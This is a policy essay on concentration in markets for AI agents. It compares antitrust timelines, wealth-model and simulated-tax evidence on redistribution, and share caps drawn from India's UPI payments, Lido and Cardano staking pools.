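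ICLE also thinks existing law can handle real exclusion of rivals. The original Italian complaint is about tying, or using one product to push another. The authority has to prove that WhatsApp and Meta AI are distinct products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users cannot get WhatsApp without Meta AI, and that tying the two can exclude rivals. The EU brought similar cases over Microsoft's media player, Google's search app on Android and Facebook Marketplace. ICLE thinks the Italian case could end differently, because rival assistants might overcome preinstallation with better products or other ways of reaching people.

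ICLE is right that markets for assistants are still changing, as ChatGPT's falling share and Claude's growth show. But Open Markets overstates the importance of how many products a company owns. Meta AI has a small measured share despite WhatsApp's reach, and ChatGPT became the leader without an operating system or a messaging service.

But much of ICLE's evidence is about entry, and the French authority found that expanding is harder than entering. A new agent can attract investors and still have no access to WhatsApp's users. The funding may even depend on investors believing that platforms will stay open.

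The case for acting early is stronger for temporary access orders than for breakups. If the Commission turns out to be wrong about WhatsApp, Meta will have carried rival chatbots for up to three years and lost some fees. If it had waited and turned out to be right, some of those rivals might no longer exist. A forecast is a weaker basis for breaking up an AI company, because a mistaken separation would be very hard to undo.

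### How slowly the cases move

Most large cases take longer than a market of agents might need to tip. This table counts the weeks from the opening of an investigation or lawsuit to the first main ruling, before any appeal:

| Case | Opened | Ruling | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2010 | June 2017 | 343 |
| FTC v. Meta (US) | December 2020 | November 2025 | 258 |
| Google Search (US) | October 2020 | August 2024 | 198 |
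| Google Android (EU) | April 2015 | July 2018 | 170 |
| WhatsApp interim measures (EU) | December 2025 | June 2026 | 27 |

The agent in the earlier example, growing 5 percentage points a week faster than its rivals, went from 10% of the market to 90% in 88 weeks. Only the interim measures would have come in time, but the agent would still have grown from 10% to 38% in the 34 weeks between Meta's ban and the Commission's order.

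Courts also need time to decide on a remedy after a ruling. In the Google Search case, Judge Mehta took 13 months after finding Google liable to decide what the company had to do.

An antitrust case can also fail because rivals grow while it is pending. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled in 2025, TikTok had become a major rival, and he found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. Supporters of early action can read the ruling as a warning about delay, though supporters of restraint can reply that the market dealt with the problem before the court did.

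Interim measures are the obvious way to speed up a case, but the Commission has rarely used them because the standard of proof is high. They are also easier to write when a company has recently changed its terms, because the authority can order it to restore the old ones. An agent marketplace that has quietly ranked its own agents first from the beginning has no earlier terms to restore, so a temporary order against it would be harder to write.

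### Who is the firm?

Antitrust law treats businesses under one owner as a single firm. EU law applies to an "undertaking", meaning an economic unit, however many legal entities it contains. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. An owner who splits one agent into thirty accounts therefore still has a single market share, although an authority must first discover that the accounts share an owner.

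The same rule means that agents with one owner may coordinate as closely as they like. If thirty separately owned coding agents agreed on a minimum price, their owners would be running an illegal cartel, but a single owner of all thirty could legally set that same minimum for them. Antitrust law could then apply only if the owner abused market power or had acquired the agents by buying rivals.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Perplexity supports the same conclusion, because it treated the agent as a tool and the user as the one who acts. The judges limited that view to the hacking laws and declined to decide who would be liable for an agent's actions in other contexts.

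Antitrust law is hardest to apply to agents that have different owners but share a supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not restrain trade. The Justice Department, however, sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents, and in November 2025 proposed a settlement that limits the use of such data. A thousand owners who rent the same agent might therefore lawfully end up charging similar prices, provided they have not agreed to do so and the supplier does not pool their confidential information.

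## Redistribution: evidence from wealth models and simulated taxes

Antitrust law does little about an owner who becomes dominant without shutting anyone out. Redistribution can reduce that owner's share too, because it applies however the gap in wealth arose. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from models, the simplest of which produce inequality even among equal agents.

### How fair bets produce one winner

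In the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002, agents meet in random pairs and bet on a fair coin. The stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, so nobody can lose everything in one bet. Suppose that A and B start with 100 each, the fraction is 20%, and each wins two of the first four bets:

| Bet | Stake | Winner | A's wealth | B's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
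| Start | | | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | A | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | B | 104 | 96 |
| 3 | 19.20 | A | 123.20 | 76.80 |
| 4 | 15.36 | B | 107.84 | 92.16 |

B has won as often as A but is almost 16 behind. While B is the poorer agent, a win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so one of each leaves it with 96% of what it had. After 50 wins and 50 losses as the poorer agent, it would have 13% of its original wealth. To stay level, it needs to win about 55% of its bets. A stakes the same sums, but they are a smaller part of A's wealth, so A can survive a longer losing streak, as Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015) explain in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*.

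The bets are fair on average, so an agent's chance of eventually winning everything equals its current share of the wealth. An agent with 5% of the wealth wins it all one time in twenty and loses nearly everything otherwise.

The outcome is the same with many agents. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, the mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a version with 1,000 agents in which the poorer agent in each transaction gains 20% of its wealth if it wins and loses 17% if it loses. One agent still ends up with practically everything, even though these terms appear to favor the poorer agent. When nearly all wealth moves to one or a few holders, it is called wealth condensation. Chance can concentrate wealth even when no agent is more capable than another.

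Smaller stakes only slow the concentration of wealth. If the agents staked 2% instead of 20%, B would take about 10,000 bets rather than 100 to fall to 13%, but an agent that trades once a minute makes that many in a week. Changing whose wealth determines the stake has a larger effect. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares the yard-sale rule with one in which the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth. Under the second rule, with a 20% stake, an agent with 120 would risk 24 and a rival with 80 would risk 16, so the pair would drift back toward equality.

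An owner can also protect itself by staking less. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) studies a version in which each agent stakes its own fraction of its wealth and the rules can favour the poorer side. Agents that stake more than a critical fraction lose everything, and much of their wealth goes to more cautious agents.

The economist Gabriel Zucman told The Pudding (2022) that the yard-sale model is more general than the models economists tend to use, but still useful as a simple statistical account of wealth. It fits trading agents fairly closely, since they profit from one another's losses. It fits less well for an agent that writes code for a client, because the fee doesn't come out of a rival's capital, so a lucky run for one agent leaves the other behind without ruining it. Agents in the model also never stop betting, whereas an owner can make a real agent stop at any time.

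### The tax that balances an advantage

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, study a version with a tax and an advantage for the rich. In its simplest form, the tax takes a fraction τ of every agent's wealth per unit of time and returns the money in equal shares. The advantage biases the coin toward the richer agent, more strongly the larger the gap in wealth, and ζ measures its strength. In a large population, the richest agent's share of all wealth, c, follows the equation

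dc/dt = c [ζ(1 − c) − τ].

If the tax τ is at least as large as the systematic advantage ζ, no agent keeps a noticeable share of the total wealth. If τ is smaller, the richest agent's share settles at 1 − τ/ζ. With ζ at 5%, a tax of 1% leaves the richest agent with 80% of the wealth, and a tax of 4% leaves it with 20%. If the coin is fair, so that wealth concentrates only through luck, any tax at all prevents one agent from taking everything.

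The formula has the same form as the earlier one for newcomers, so taxing wealth and sharing it among very many agents slows a leader just as steady entry does.

Boghosian's best fit to 2016 US household wealth has τ at 0.036 and ζ at 0.050. By the formula, a vanishingly small group would hold 28% of all wealth. The fit is very close, but it doesn't prove that biased coin flips are the cause. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes lasting differences in the returns people earn on their wealth and also gets a realistic result, in which the richest 1% hold about 24% of wealth. If that explanation is right, luck matters less than Boghosian suggests.

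An authority could tilt the contest toward the poorer side instead of taxing the winners. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (Villafañe, Giordano and Laguna, 2025) compared this with sharing out economic growth in favour of the poor, using 2,500 agents. In the main comparison, how the growth was shared hardly mattered once the tilt was strong enough for an agent with a third of its opponent's wealth to win 60% of the time. But the comparison favoured the tilt, which affected every bet, while growth added only 0.1% to total wealth in each round of 2,500 bets. Still, a marketplace could apply a tilt more easily than a tax. Chiu and colleagues' suggestion that platforms help agents with weak reputations get work is a tilt of this kind.

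### When one agent is better

Redistribution has more to do when the leader is more capable and not just lucky or rich. Suppose two agents hold all the wealth, and the leader, with a share x, grows faster by s. Each week an authority takes a fraction t of all wealth and gives half of the money to each agent. The leader pays t·x and gets back t/2, so

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) + t(1/2 − x).

The replicator term, s·x(1 − x), pushes the leader's share toward 100%, and the tax term pulls it back toward 50%. If the leader's growth rate is 5 percentage points a week higher, its share settles at 91% when t is 1% and at 71% when t is 5%.

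The same tax does more when more agents share the proceeds. With N agents, of which all but the leader are equally good, 1/N replaces 1/2 in the equation. These are the leader's final shares:

| Weekly tax on wealth | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 82% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| 5% | 71% | 32% | 10% |

These taxes are much higher than real wealth taxes. A tax of 1% a week would take 41% of an otherwise unchanged fortune in a year, whereas Norway's wealth tax, one of the few still in force, takes about 1% a year. A tax the size of Norway's could restrain an agent whose wealth grew a few percentage points a year faster than its rivals', but not one whose wealth grew a few points a week faster.

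The equation also assumes that the weaker agents' owners reinvest the redistributed money in competing. If they spend it on something else, the tax may reduce the leader's share of wealth without reducing its share of the market. If they use it to rent a better model, the leader's advantage shrinks and the tax can eventually stop.

### Regressive taxes and the cost to growth

A tax can make concentration worse if it falls mainly on small agents. *Phase Transitions in Economic Inequality* (Giordano, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 agents that all pay tax into a common pot. At each step, a new agent replaces the poorest one and starts with a random amount of wealth that, on average, equals the tax collected. This resembles a levy that pays for start-ups to replace failed firms. Each agent's payment is proportional to its wealth raised to the power α. All agents pay the same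 sum if α is 0 and the same percentage of their wealth if α is 1. Above 1, richer agents pay a higher percentage.

Under regressive taxes (α below 1), a few agents became so rich that they were never at risk of replacement. At a moderate level of taxation with α at 0.5, a single agent could end up with almost everything. Raising the total tax far enough made inequality drop suddenly, and lowering it again brought inequality back, but at a different tax level. Over some range of tax levels, a tax can therefore keep an equal population equal but be too weak to break up an existing rich group, which is an argument for introducing the tax early. Neutral and progressive taxes caused no such jumps and prevented wealth from condensing in a few agents.

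The agents in this model don't trade or compete, so its tax rates mean little for real markets. The warning about regressive taxes is still useful, because a fixed registration fee for every agent supplier would have α = 0, as would the fixed part of regulatory compliance costs.

Taxes may also slow growth. *Growth versus equity in a stochastic multiplicative wealth model* (dos Santos, 2026) models agents whose wealth grows by a random percentage every period. Revenue from a flat wealth tax is shared equally among them, but the tax also discourages production, so average growth falls as the rate rises. If this disincentive is strong enough, higher taxes reduce inequality only up to a point, a pattern dos Santos calls an inequality Laffer curve. In the main example, the Gini coefficient is lowest at a tax rate of about 56% and rises at higher rates.

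This happens because random gains and losses stay the same size while average growth collapses, so luck makes a bigger relative difference to each agent's wealth. But the disincentive has to be enormous. In the example, each percentage point of tax lowers growth by 1.2 points, so at the turning point the average agent loses 62% of its wealth every period. Dos Santos puts the threshold for the effect at 0.37 points of growth per point of tax, but the paper's equation gives 1.05. The paper also reports a lowest Gini coefficient of about 0.20, while its formulas and settings imply about 0.06.

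A mild disincentive produces a more ordinary trade-off. If each point of tax lowers growth by a tenth of a point, a 10% tax reduces growth from 5% to 4% a period. By the model's formulas, this tax holds the Gini coefficient near 0.11, whereas with no tax nearly all wealth would end up in a few hands. After 50 periods, however, total wealth is 38% lower than it would be without the tax. Redistribution still limits concentration in this case, but the society has to decide whether that is worth the lost wealth.

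### AI systems as tax designers

In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built the AI Economist, a small simulated world in which agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. A software planner learned by trial and error which taxes gave the highest product of equality and productivity. Its taxes scored 16% higher on this measure than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

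Newer simulations use language models. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used one model to set taxes for 50 households, also run by a language model, over 120 months. The model's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula and the US federal income tax for the first 40 months and then did better than both, with inflation of about 8%. The economy without taxes did worst throughout, with unemployment above 10%. This is a reason for some suspicion about the simulation, because almost any redistribution will look good in an economy that stagnates without taxes.

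In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers, each with personal views about tax and skills drawn from US census data. The planner that set their taxes reached 90% of the best achievable welfare, but only if it kept each tax schedule for at least 128 steps. It reached 62% when it changed the rates every 8 steps, because the workers had no time to adjust. Karten and colleagues describe the planner's results as better than those of Saez's formula in some places and similar in others, so its advantage is probably small.

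None of these systems provides much evidence yet about a market of AI agents. The taxpayers are simulated people who choose how many hours to work, and they can't copy themselves or divide their income among several accounts. The simulations are more useful for finding loopholes in a proposed tax before a government adopts it. In the AI Economist, for example, simulated taxpayers found ways to avoid tax.

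### Equal budgets for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, propose building redistribution into the market. Agents would use their own currency in a partly separate economy. Each user would get the same amount of this currency, and their agents would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority for urgent tasks.

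The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. If one user spends all their credits on fast computing, another spends the same amount on data, and neither would swap, the division passes. The outcome reflects what people want most rather than how much money they had at the start.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more cleverly and get more out of what it buys. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other protection.

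Equal starting budgets don't stay equal, just as wealth in the yard-sale model concentrates even though everyone starts with the same amount. Tomašev and colleagues mention issuing new credits periodically, and how often this happens matters a great deal. Suppose two agents start with equal budgets and one's budget grows 5 percentage points a week faster. The leader's share of the credits peaks at 62% if the organisers reset the budgets every ten weeks, and at 93% if they reset them once a year.

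The proposal also depends on preventing owners from buying credits with ordinary money, since the rich would then have more of them. Even with that rule, a rich owner can still rent computing power outside the system. The scheme is most promising for resources that one organisation controls, such as a university's computers, where nobody can avoid the auction by buying elsewhere.

### Taxing tokens, computing or capital

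Most tax proposals would give the money to people, not to competing agents. A supplier with 90% of the market could pay half its profit in tax and keep its market share, though its gains would be less concentrated.

A profit tax can slow concentration if companies grow by reinvesting their profits. A 50% tax halves every company's growth rate, and so halves the leader's lead in growth rate. In the earlier example of a lead that fades by 1% a week, this would cut the agent's final share from 60% to 11%, even if the government wasted the revenue. This estimate assumes that rivals catch up as fast as before, although the tax leaves them less money to do so. It also wouldn't apply to a supplier that pays for its growth with investors' money.

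Wossnig lists several recent American proposals. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on AI companies for every token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a token tax to help workers. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models.

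Dave Friedman, responding to Cuban, objected that a token is an accounting unit with no fixed value, and that companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. He also argued that a fixed charge could not keep up with prices that fall about 200-fold a year. Stanford's AI Index reported a slower fall, roughly 17-fold a year, but that is still fast enough to make a fixed charge unworkable. These objections mostly don't apply to a charge set as a percentage of revenue, as Weinberg and Amodei suggested.

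Economists disagree about whether to tax AI specifically. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main options in one model. Production requires hardware and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all of it, companies can copy the software onto every available chip, and hardware becomes the bottleneck. The owners of chips and robots then receive nearly all income, while the share going to AI software falls toward zero. A token tax can reduce inequality at first but eventually has almost nothing to tax. Growiec and colleagues therefore prefer taxing capital, including computing hardware, and paying the proceeds to everyone as a basic income.

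They think universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital that they can't sell, might work better still. It changes who owns the wealth, whereas a tax leaves ownership concentrated and gives the owners a reason to evade it. But people who own part of a dominant supplier might be less keen to see competitors challenge it, because they profit as shareholders from the high prices they pay as customers.

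In Wossnig's model, by contrast, the lasting surplus is the fee that AI companies charge for their technology. The fee amounts to about an eighth of the economy's output, and Wossnig expects it to grow if the market becomes more concentrated. A country that imports AI pays this fee to foreign suppliers, so its taxes on computing, tokens or corporate profits largely miss it. A levy on the supplier's sales in the country, or on the payment as it leaves, would capture it.

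Which view is right depends on how much suppliers compete. If several offer equally good models, none can charge much more than the cost of the chips, and the income goes to hardware, as Growiec and colleagues expect. If one or two have much better models than the rest, they can keep charging for the software. A government that doesn't know which will happen would be safer with a broad tax on profits or capital than with one on tokens.

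According to Wossnig, the International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, both preferred broader taxes on capital or consumption to singling out AI. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour consumption taxes while AI is gradually replacing labour, because a constant consumption tax does not discourage investment. They accept that such a tax could fail later if AI systems used large amounts of output for purposes other than human consumption.

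In Wossnig's simulation of a country that hosts the AI companies, taxes on wealth reduced wealth inequality much more than taxes on income did. Wealth taxes lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income left it near 0.63. An income tax can make living standards more equal without changing who owns the AI.

### Relocation and split holdings

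The fall to 0.15 depends on how much the rich avoid the tax. Wossnig assumes that for each percentage point of wealth tax, households move 2% of their shareholdings abroad and declare about 0.75% less wealth. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found a far larger response in Switzerland, where a cut of one percentage point in a canton's wealth tax raised reported wealth by at least 43% over six years. Swiss taxpayers can move to another canton more easily than most people can change countries, but Wossnig's assumption still looks optimistic.

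Moving a data centre takes years, but an AI company can transfer the rights to a model on paper. Friedman and the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey both objected that if the US taxed only its own suppliers, customers could rent foreign models instead. A tax on all sales to American customers, whoever the supplier, would largely avoid this, but it would miss owners who run open-weight models on their own machines.

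Governments could also tax land, which can't be moved, and the electricity that data centres use, which is already metered. But natural resources account for less than 5% of all income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, so these taxes might not raise enough. Another plan they discuss would require companies to buy tradable permits from the state before building computers or robots. This would be harder to evade, because companies would pay before they had anything to hide or move, but the highest bidders would still own the machines.

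Owners of AI agents can avoid a progressive tax more cheaply by splitting their holdings. If a marketplace taxes each agent at 5% of its wealth above 100,000, an owner with 1,000,000 in one agent pays 45,000. If the owner divides the money equally among ten copies, each has exactly 100,000 and the tax is zero.

A flat tax removes that incentive, but equal payments to every agent give owners a reason to open more accounts. In the two-agent example, a weekly tax of 5% held the leader to 71% of the wealth. If the leader's owner opens nine accounts and the rival has one, the leader gets back nine-tenths of the shared money and its share settles at 95%. Even if the two owners' agents were equally good, the owner with nine accounts would end up with 90% of the wealth.

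The authority therefore has to tax and pay owners rather than agents, so it must find out who owns each agent. Companies can hide ownership behind other companies. Payments to individual people are safer, because a person is much harder to copy than an agent, but they require a reliable way to prove that each recipient is a different person.

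## Share caps: evidence from payments and blockchains

A share cap forbids any one participant from exceeding a set share of a market, however it gained that share. To enforce a cap, an authority only has to measure shares and act on the result. It doesn't have to prove that the leader shut out rivals or find a tax rate that offsets the leader's advantage. Even so, measuring and acting have both proved difficult. India has had a cap on payment apps since 2020 but has never enforced it. The blockchain Cardano enforces a cap automatically, but its largest operators avoid it by splitting into several pools.

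### What a cap allows

A 30% cap needs at least four participants, because three can supply only 90% of the market. It still permits shares of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, which give an HHI of 2,800, above the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration.

A cap of C percent on each participant's share keeps the HHI at or below 100 × C, because each squared share is at most C times the share itself, and the shares add up to 100.

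| Cap | Fewest participants | Highest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 3 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 4 | 2,800 |
| 20% | 5 | 2,000 |
| 18% | 6 | 1,720 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 |

An authority that wanted to be sure of staying below 1,800 would need a cap of about 18%, much stricter than India's.

The authority also has to decide what to count. A 30% cap on AI assistants would apply only to ChatGPT under Sensor Tower's user numbers, but it would also apply to Gemini under Google's own figure, which puts Gemini at 34%.

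Averaging an agent's share over a long period smooths out a busy week but delays action. The agent in the earlier example grows 5 percentage points a week faster than its rivals. By the time its three-month average share reaches 30%, its current share is already 37%.

The authority must also decide what counts as a single participant, which could be an agent, an owner or a supplier, and what happens when a participant exceeds the cap. It can stop the participant from taking new customers, as India's rule does, or pay the participant less for business above the cap, as Cardano does. It could also order the participant to sell part of its business.

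### India's cap on payment apps

Indians use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) to send money instantly between bank accounts, through apps such as PhonePe and Google Pay. The network handles more than 23 billion payments a month, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe Google Pay combined UPI market share drops below 80* (2026). The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the network and sets its rules.

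In March 2020, the authorities froze the operations of Yes Bank, which was failing. PhonePe connected to UPI only through Yes Bank, so the app stopped working, and UPI transactions fell by 40% during the day-long outage, as Deccan Herald's *Yes Bank crash hits the UPI gravy train* reported. That November, NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2020) limited each app to 30% of UPI transactions over the preceding three months. The circular mentions only "risks", but a source in Inc42's *Govt Caps UPI Transactions To Limit Negative Impact On Payment System* linked the cap to the danger of outages when one company is too large.

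Under NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), NPCI counts the number of payments, not their value, so a payment for a cup of tea counts as much as a month's rent. Each payment counts toward the payer's app. There is no limit on how many payments an app may receive.

NPCI counts together all the payment addresses that one app issues through different banks, so an app can't avoid the cap by using several banks. But NPCI does not count together different apps with the same parent company. Walmart backs PhonePe and also controls Flipkart, which owns the newer app super.money. A customer who moves from PhonePe to super.money therefore brings PhonePe closer to compliance, even though both apps belong to the same group.

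An app gets a first warning when its share reaches 25% and a second just above 27%. Above 30%, it must stop signing up new users, but existing users can continue as before. NPCI can grant exemptions of up to six months, during which the app may accept up to half of its usual sign-up requests and must tell everyone else that they will have to wait.

The cap would work slowly because existing users stay. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says that UPI has 450 million users and that another 600 million Indians could join. PhonePe handles 45.1% of payments, about as many as 203 million average users make. Its share would fall to the 30% cap if UPI grew to about 677 million users and all 227 million newcomers chose other apps. UPI has gained about 150 million users in the past three years. At that rate, PhonePe would need about four and a half years to comply, and longer if newcomers pay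 less often than existing users.

### Why India keeps postponing enforcement

Apps already above the limit originally had until the end of 2022 to comply. That December, NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) gave them two more years, citing UPI's growth potential and the need for other apps to reach more customers. On December 31, 2024, NPCI extended the deadline to the end of 2026. *India delays UPI payments market share cap* (Kalra, 2024) cites a person familiar with the discussions who gave much the same reasons.

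NPCI faced a dilemma because the market leaders were bringing in the new users it wanted. A source told Reuters that PhonePe and Google Pay could not reduce their shares without hurting UPI's growth, according to NDTV's *India To Delay UPI Payments Market Cap, Will Help PhonePe, Google Pay* (2024). Rivals were not ready to replace them because India barred companies from charging for UPI payments, which gave banks, WhatsApp and Amazon Pay little reason to promote the service. PhonePe and Google Pay could at least sell loans and insurance to their many users.

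NPCI also held back one possible challenger. It let WhatsApp offer UPI payments in 2020 but allowed it to add users only in stages, a limit it did not place on the two leaders. In April 2024, WhatsApp had 0.2% of payments. NPCI removed the restriction after about four years, on the same day it postponed the cap for the second time, as it announced in *WhatsApp Pay Can Now Extend UPI Services To All Users in India* (2024).

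Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) reported on November 30 that NPCI had not decided whether to postpone the cap a third time but would probably do so, for a shorter period. The decision depends partly on a planned fee that merchants would pay on large payments, which would give small apps income to spend on winning customers. In October, NPCI put off the fee until after Diwali, according to VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026). It had still not taken effect at the end of November. The fee may help competition less than its supporters hope, because the leading apps would presumably collect most of it.

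NPCI could also raise the cap. If it were 40%, Google Pay would comply, but PhonePe would still exceed it. A 40% cap would permit an HHI of up to 3,600, which is higher than UPI's current HHI of about 3,100.

### The leaders shrank anyway

In the years after NPCI announced the cap, the market became more concentrated. The combined share of PhonePe and Google Pay rose from 80% in 2021 to 86% in May 2024. Then it began to fall:

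| | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 77.0% |
| Their contribution to the HHI | 3,674 | 3,052 |

NPCI had not stopped either app from signing up users, so enforcement did not cause this fall. The threat of enforcement might have caused it, if the leaders held back to avoid a confrontation. *Big on UPI, behind on RuPay* (Business Standard, 2026) reports, citing people in the industry, that the large apps are not competing for credit card payments over UPI. That would fit deliberate restraint, but also a lack of interest in that business. PhonePe was much further above the limit than Google Pay, yet it lost 2.6 percentage points while Google Pay lost 5.5, which suggests that the threat had little effect.

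Ordinary competition explains the fall better. Outlook Business reports that Navi and super.money gained a combined 5.5% of payments within two years of launching. NPCI invested in its own app, BHIM, whose share grew fivefold to 1%. Several small apps attracted users with cashback and rewards on credit cards. NPCI also approved 20 new app providers in 2024 and began easing the rule that every app must offer the same features.

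Nigam argues that PhonePe's size does not keep anyone out, and the growth of the new apps partly supports this. But most of them are still tiny, and Paytm, the third-largest app, handled only 8.1% of payments in September. As with AI assistants in France, entering the market seems easier than expanding in it.

### Lido's vote against a limit

Ethereum's validators, who add new blocks of transactions, must deposit ether as security, called their stake. Lido collects ether from many people, stakes it through independent operators and shares the rewards. It held nearly a third of all staked ether in 2024, according to *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024).

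On Ethereum, anyone with more than a third of the stake can prevent blocks from becoming final, because finality requires approval from validators with two-thirds of the stake. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) explains that a pool above such a threshold can also make outsized profits, for instance by censoring transactions or reordering them across several blocks. Pools therefore have an incentive to exceed the threshold.

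In 2022, holders of Lido's governance tokens voted on whether Lido should limit its own share, and more than 99% of the votes were against it. This was unsurprising, since the voters stood to gain from Lido's fees. The following year, several smaller pools, including Rocket Pool and StakeWise, pledged to stay below 22%. Three pools of that size would have 66% of the stake, just short of two-thirds. The pledge required little of them, since none was close to 22%. Lido's share later fell to about a quarter without any cap, as rivals grew.

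Lido's defenders argue that it is not one participant, because many separate operators run its validators. Each operator is well below any proposed limit. The 2023 study found that Ethereum looks far more decentralised when these operators are counted separately than when Lido is counted as one participant. It also noted that the operators share incentives and points of failure.

Splitting Lido into several pools would not necessarily have fixed this. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* found that some operators serve several pools from the same machine. If that machine goes offline, validators from different pools fail together.

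### Cardano's limit and the operators who split

Cardano pays people to keep its records, much as Ethereum does. Most holders of its currency, ada, delegate it to a pool, whose operator does the work for them. The operator takes a fee from the pool's rewards, and the delegators share the rest.

Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, designed the limit. They proved that if rewards are simply proportional to a pool's size, at most one pool survives, because merging saves running costs. Their solution is to stop raising a pool's reward once it has 1/k of all ada, where k is the desired number of pools. For a pool at or above that size,

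reward ∝ 1/k + a × p,

where p is the operator's own share of all ada, which the operator has pledged to the pool, and a sets the size of the bonus for pledging. The scheme has run on Cardano since July 2020, as *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) notes. The limit is currently 0.2%, which corresponds to 500 pools, and a is 0.3, according to Cexplorer's *Comparing Cardano and Bitcoin pools*.

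If a pool grows to twice the limit, its total reward stays the same as at the limit, so each delegator gets about half as much. This gives delegators a good reason to move, but the cap doesn't force them to leave or prevent others from joining.

An operator can get around the cap by opening a second pool. The pledge bonus should discourage this, because an operator who divides the same money among ten pools can pledge only a tenth as much to each, making them less attractive to delegators. In theory, rational delegators then choose 500 equal pools, and an operator who wants several of them needs proportionally more money.

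In practice, the bonus is too small to deter operators from running several pools. An operator who owns 1% of the stake in a full pool raises the pool's reward by only 0.3%. The operator can earn far more in fees from another nine pools than it would lose by giving up that bonus. Henin (2026) reported in May that 78% of delegated ada was in pools whose operators had pledged less than 1%.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh warned in *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (2022) that the cap could lead some operators to run several pools. By 2026 this had happened on a large scale. *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, an analysis by Cardano's developer, Input Output, found that 83 operators with more than one pool controlled 76.7% of the ada in pools large enough to produce blocks regularly. They ran 449 such pools. Of the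 48 largest operators in this group, 42 pledged nothing. Many are exchanges and custodians, which cannot pledge their customers' money.

According to Input Output, the number of operators with several pools had grown from 23 to 85, and their pools from 135 to 660, counting small ones. Input Output helped design the scheme, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this failure. *The Rising Influence of Known Pool Groups in Cardano Block Production*, a separate analysis posted on Cardano's forum, also found that groups of pools have more influence over block production than single pools.

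The cap may still have reduced concentration. If the 83 operators were equal in size, they would add only 71 points to the HHI. Even allowing for some very large operators, Cardano is much less concentrated than UPI or Ethereum's block building. But it has far fewer independent operators than the 500 the scheme aimed for.

A proposed fix, CIP-0050, would pay each pool rewards on no more than 100 times the ada its operator pledged to it. An operator with 500,000 ada could then earn rewards on at most 50 million, so splitting into several pools would gain nothing. The exchanges would have to pledge ada of their own or lose this business, because a pool without a pledge would earn nothing. The proposal would also favour rich operators, since the amount they could manage would depend on how much they own.

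### Whom to cap in a market of agents

An AI agent is even easier to split than a Cardano pool, because a new account can run an exact copy of a successful agent. If a marketplace limited each agent to 30% of jobs, an owner with 90% could comply by opening two more accounts. A cap therefore has to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, as does a limit on job capacity or a progressive tax.

India can do this fairly easily because NPCI approves every app and can count every payment. Cardano, however, lets anyone register a pool. Input Output's *Detailed per-entity descriptions grouped by archetype* attributes 47 active pools to the exchange Coinbase. The pools have generic or random names, so analysts had to connect them through clues such as the web addresses of their servers. Twenty-three of the pools were nearly full, so Coinbase had roughly 20 times the limit for one pool in those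 alone.

A marketplace for agents could require proof of identity before it pays anyone. That would stop careless evasion, but a determined owner could register agents in other people's names and have those people pass on 95% of the earnings. The marketplace would therefore also need to establish who controls each agent and who keeps its earnings. Model suppliers could help, because they know which customers pay for an agent's computing, but not when owners run open-weight models on their own machines.

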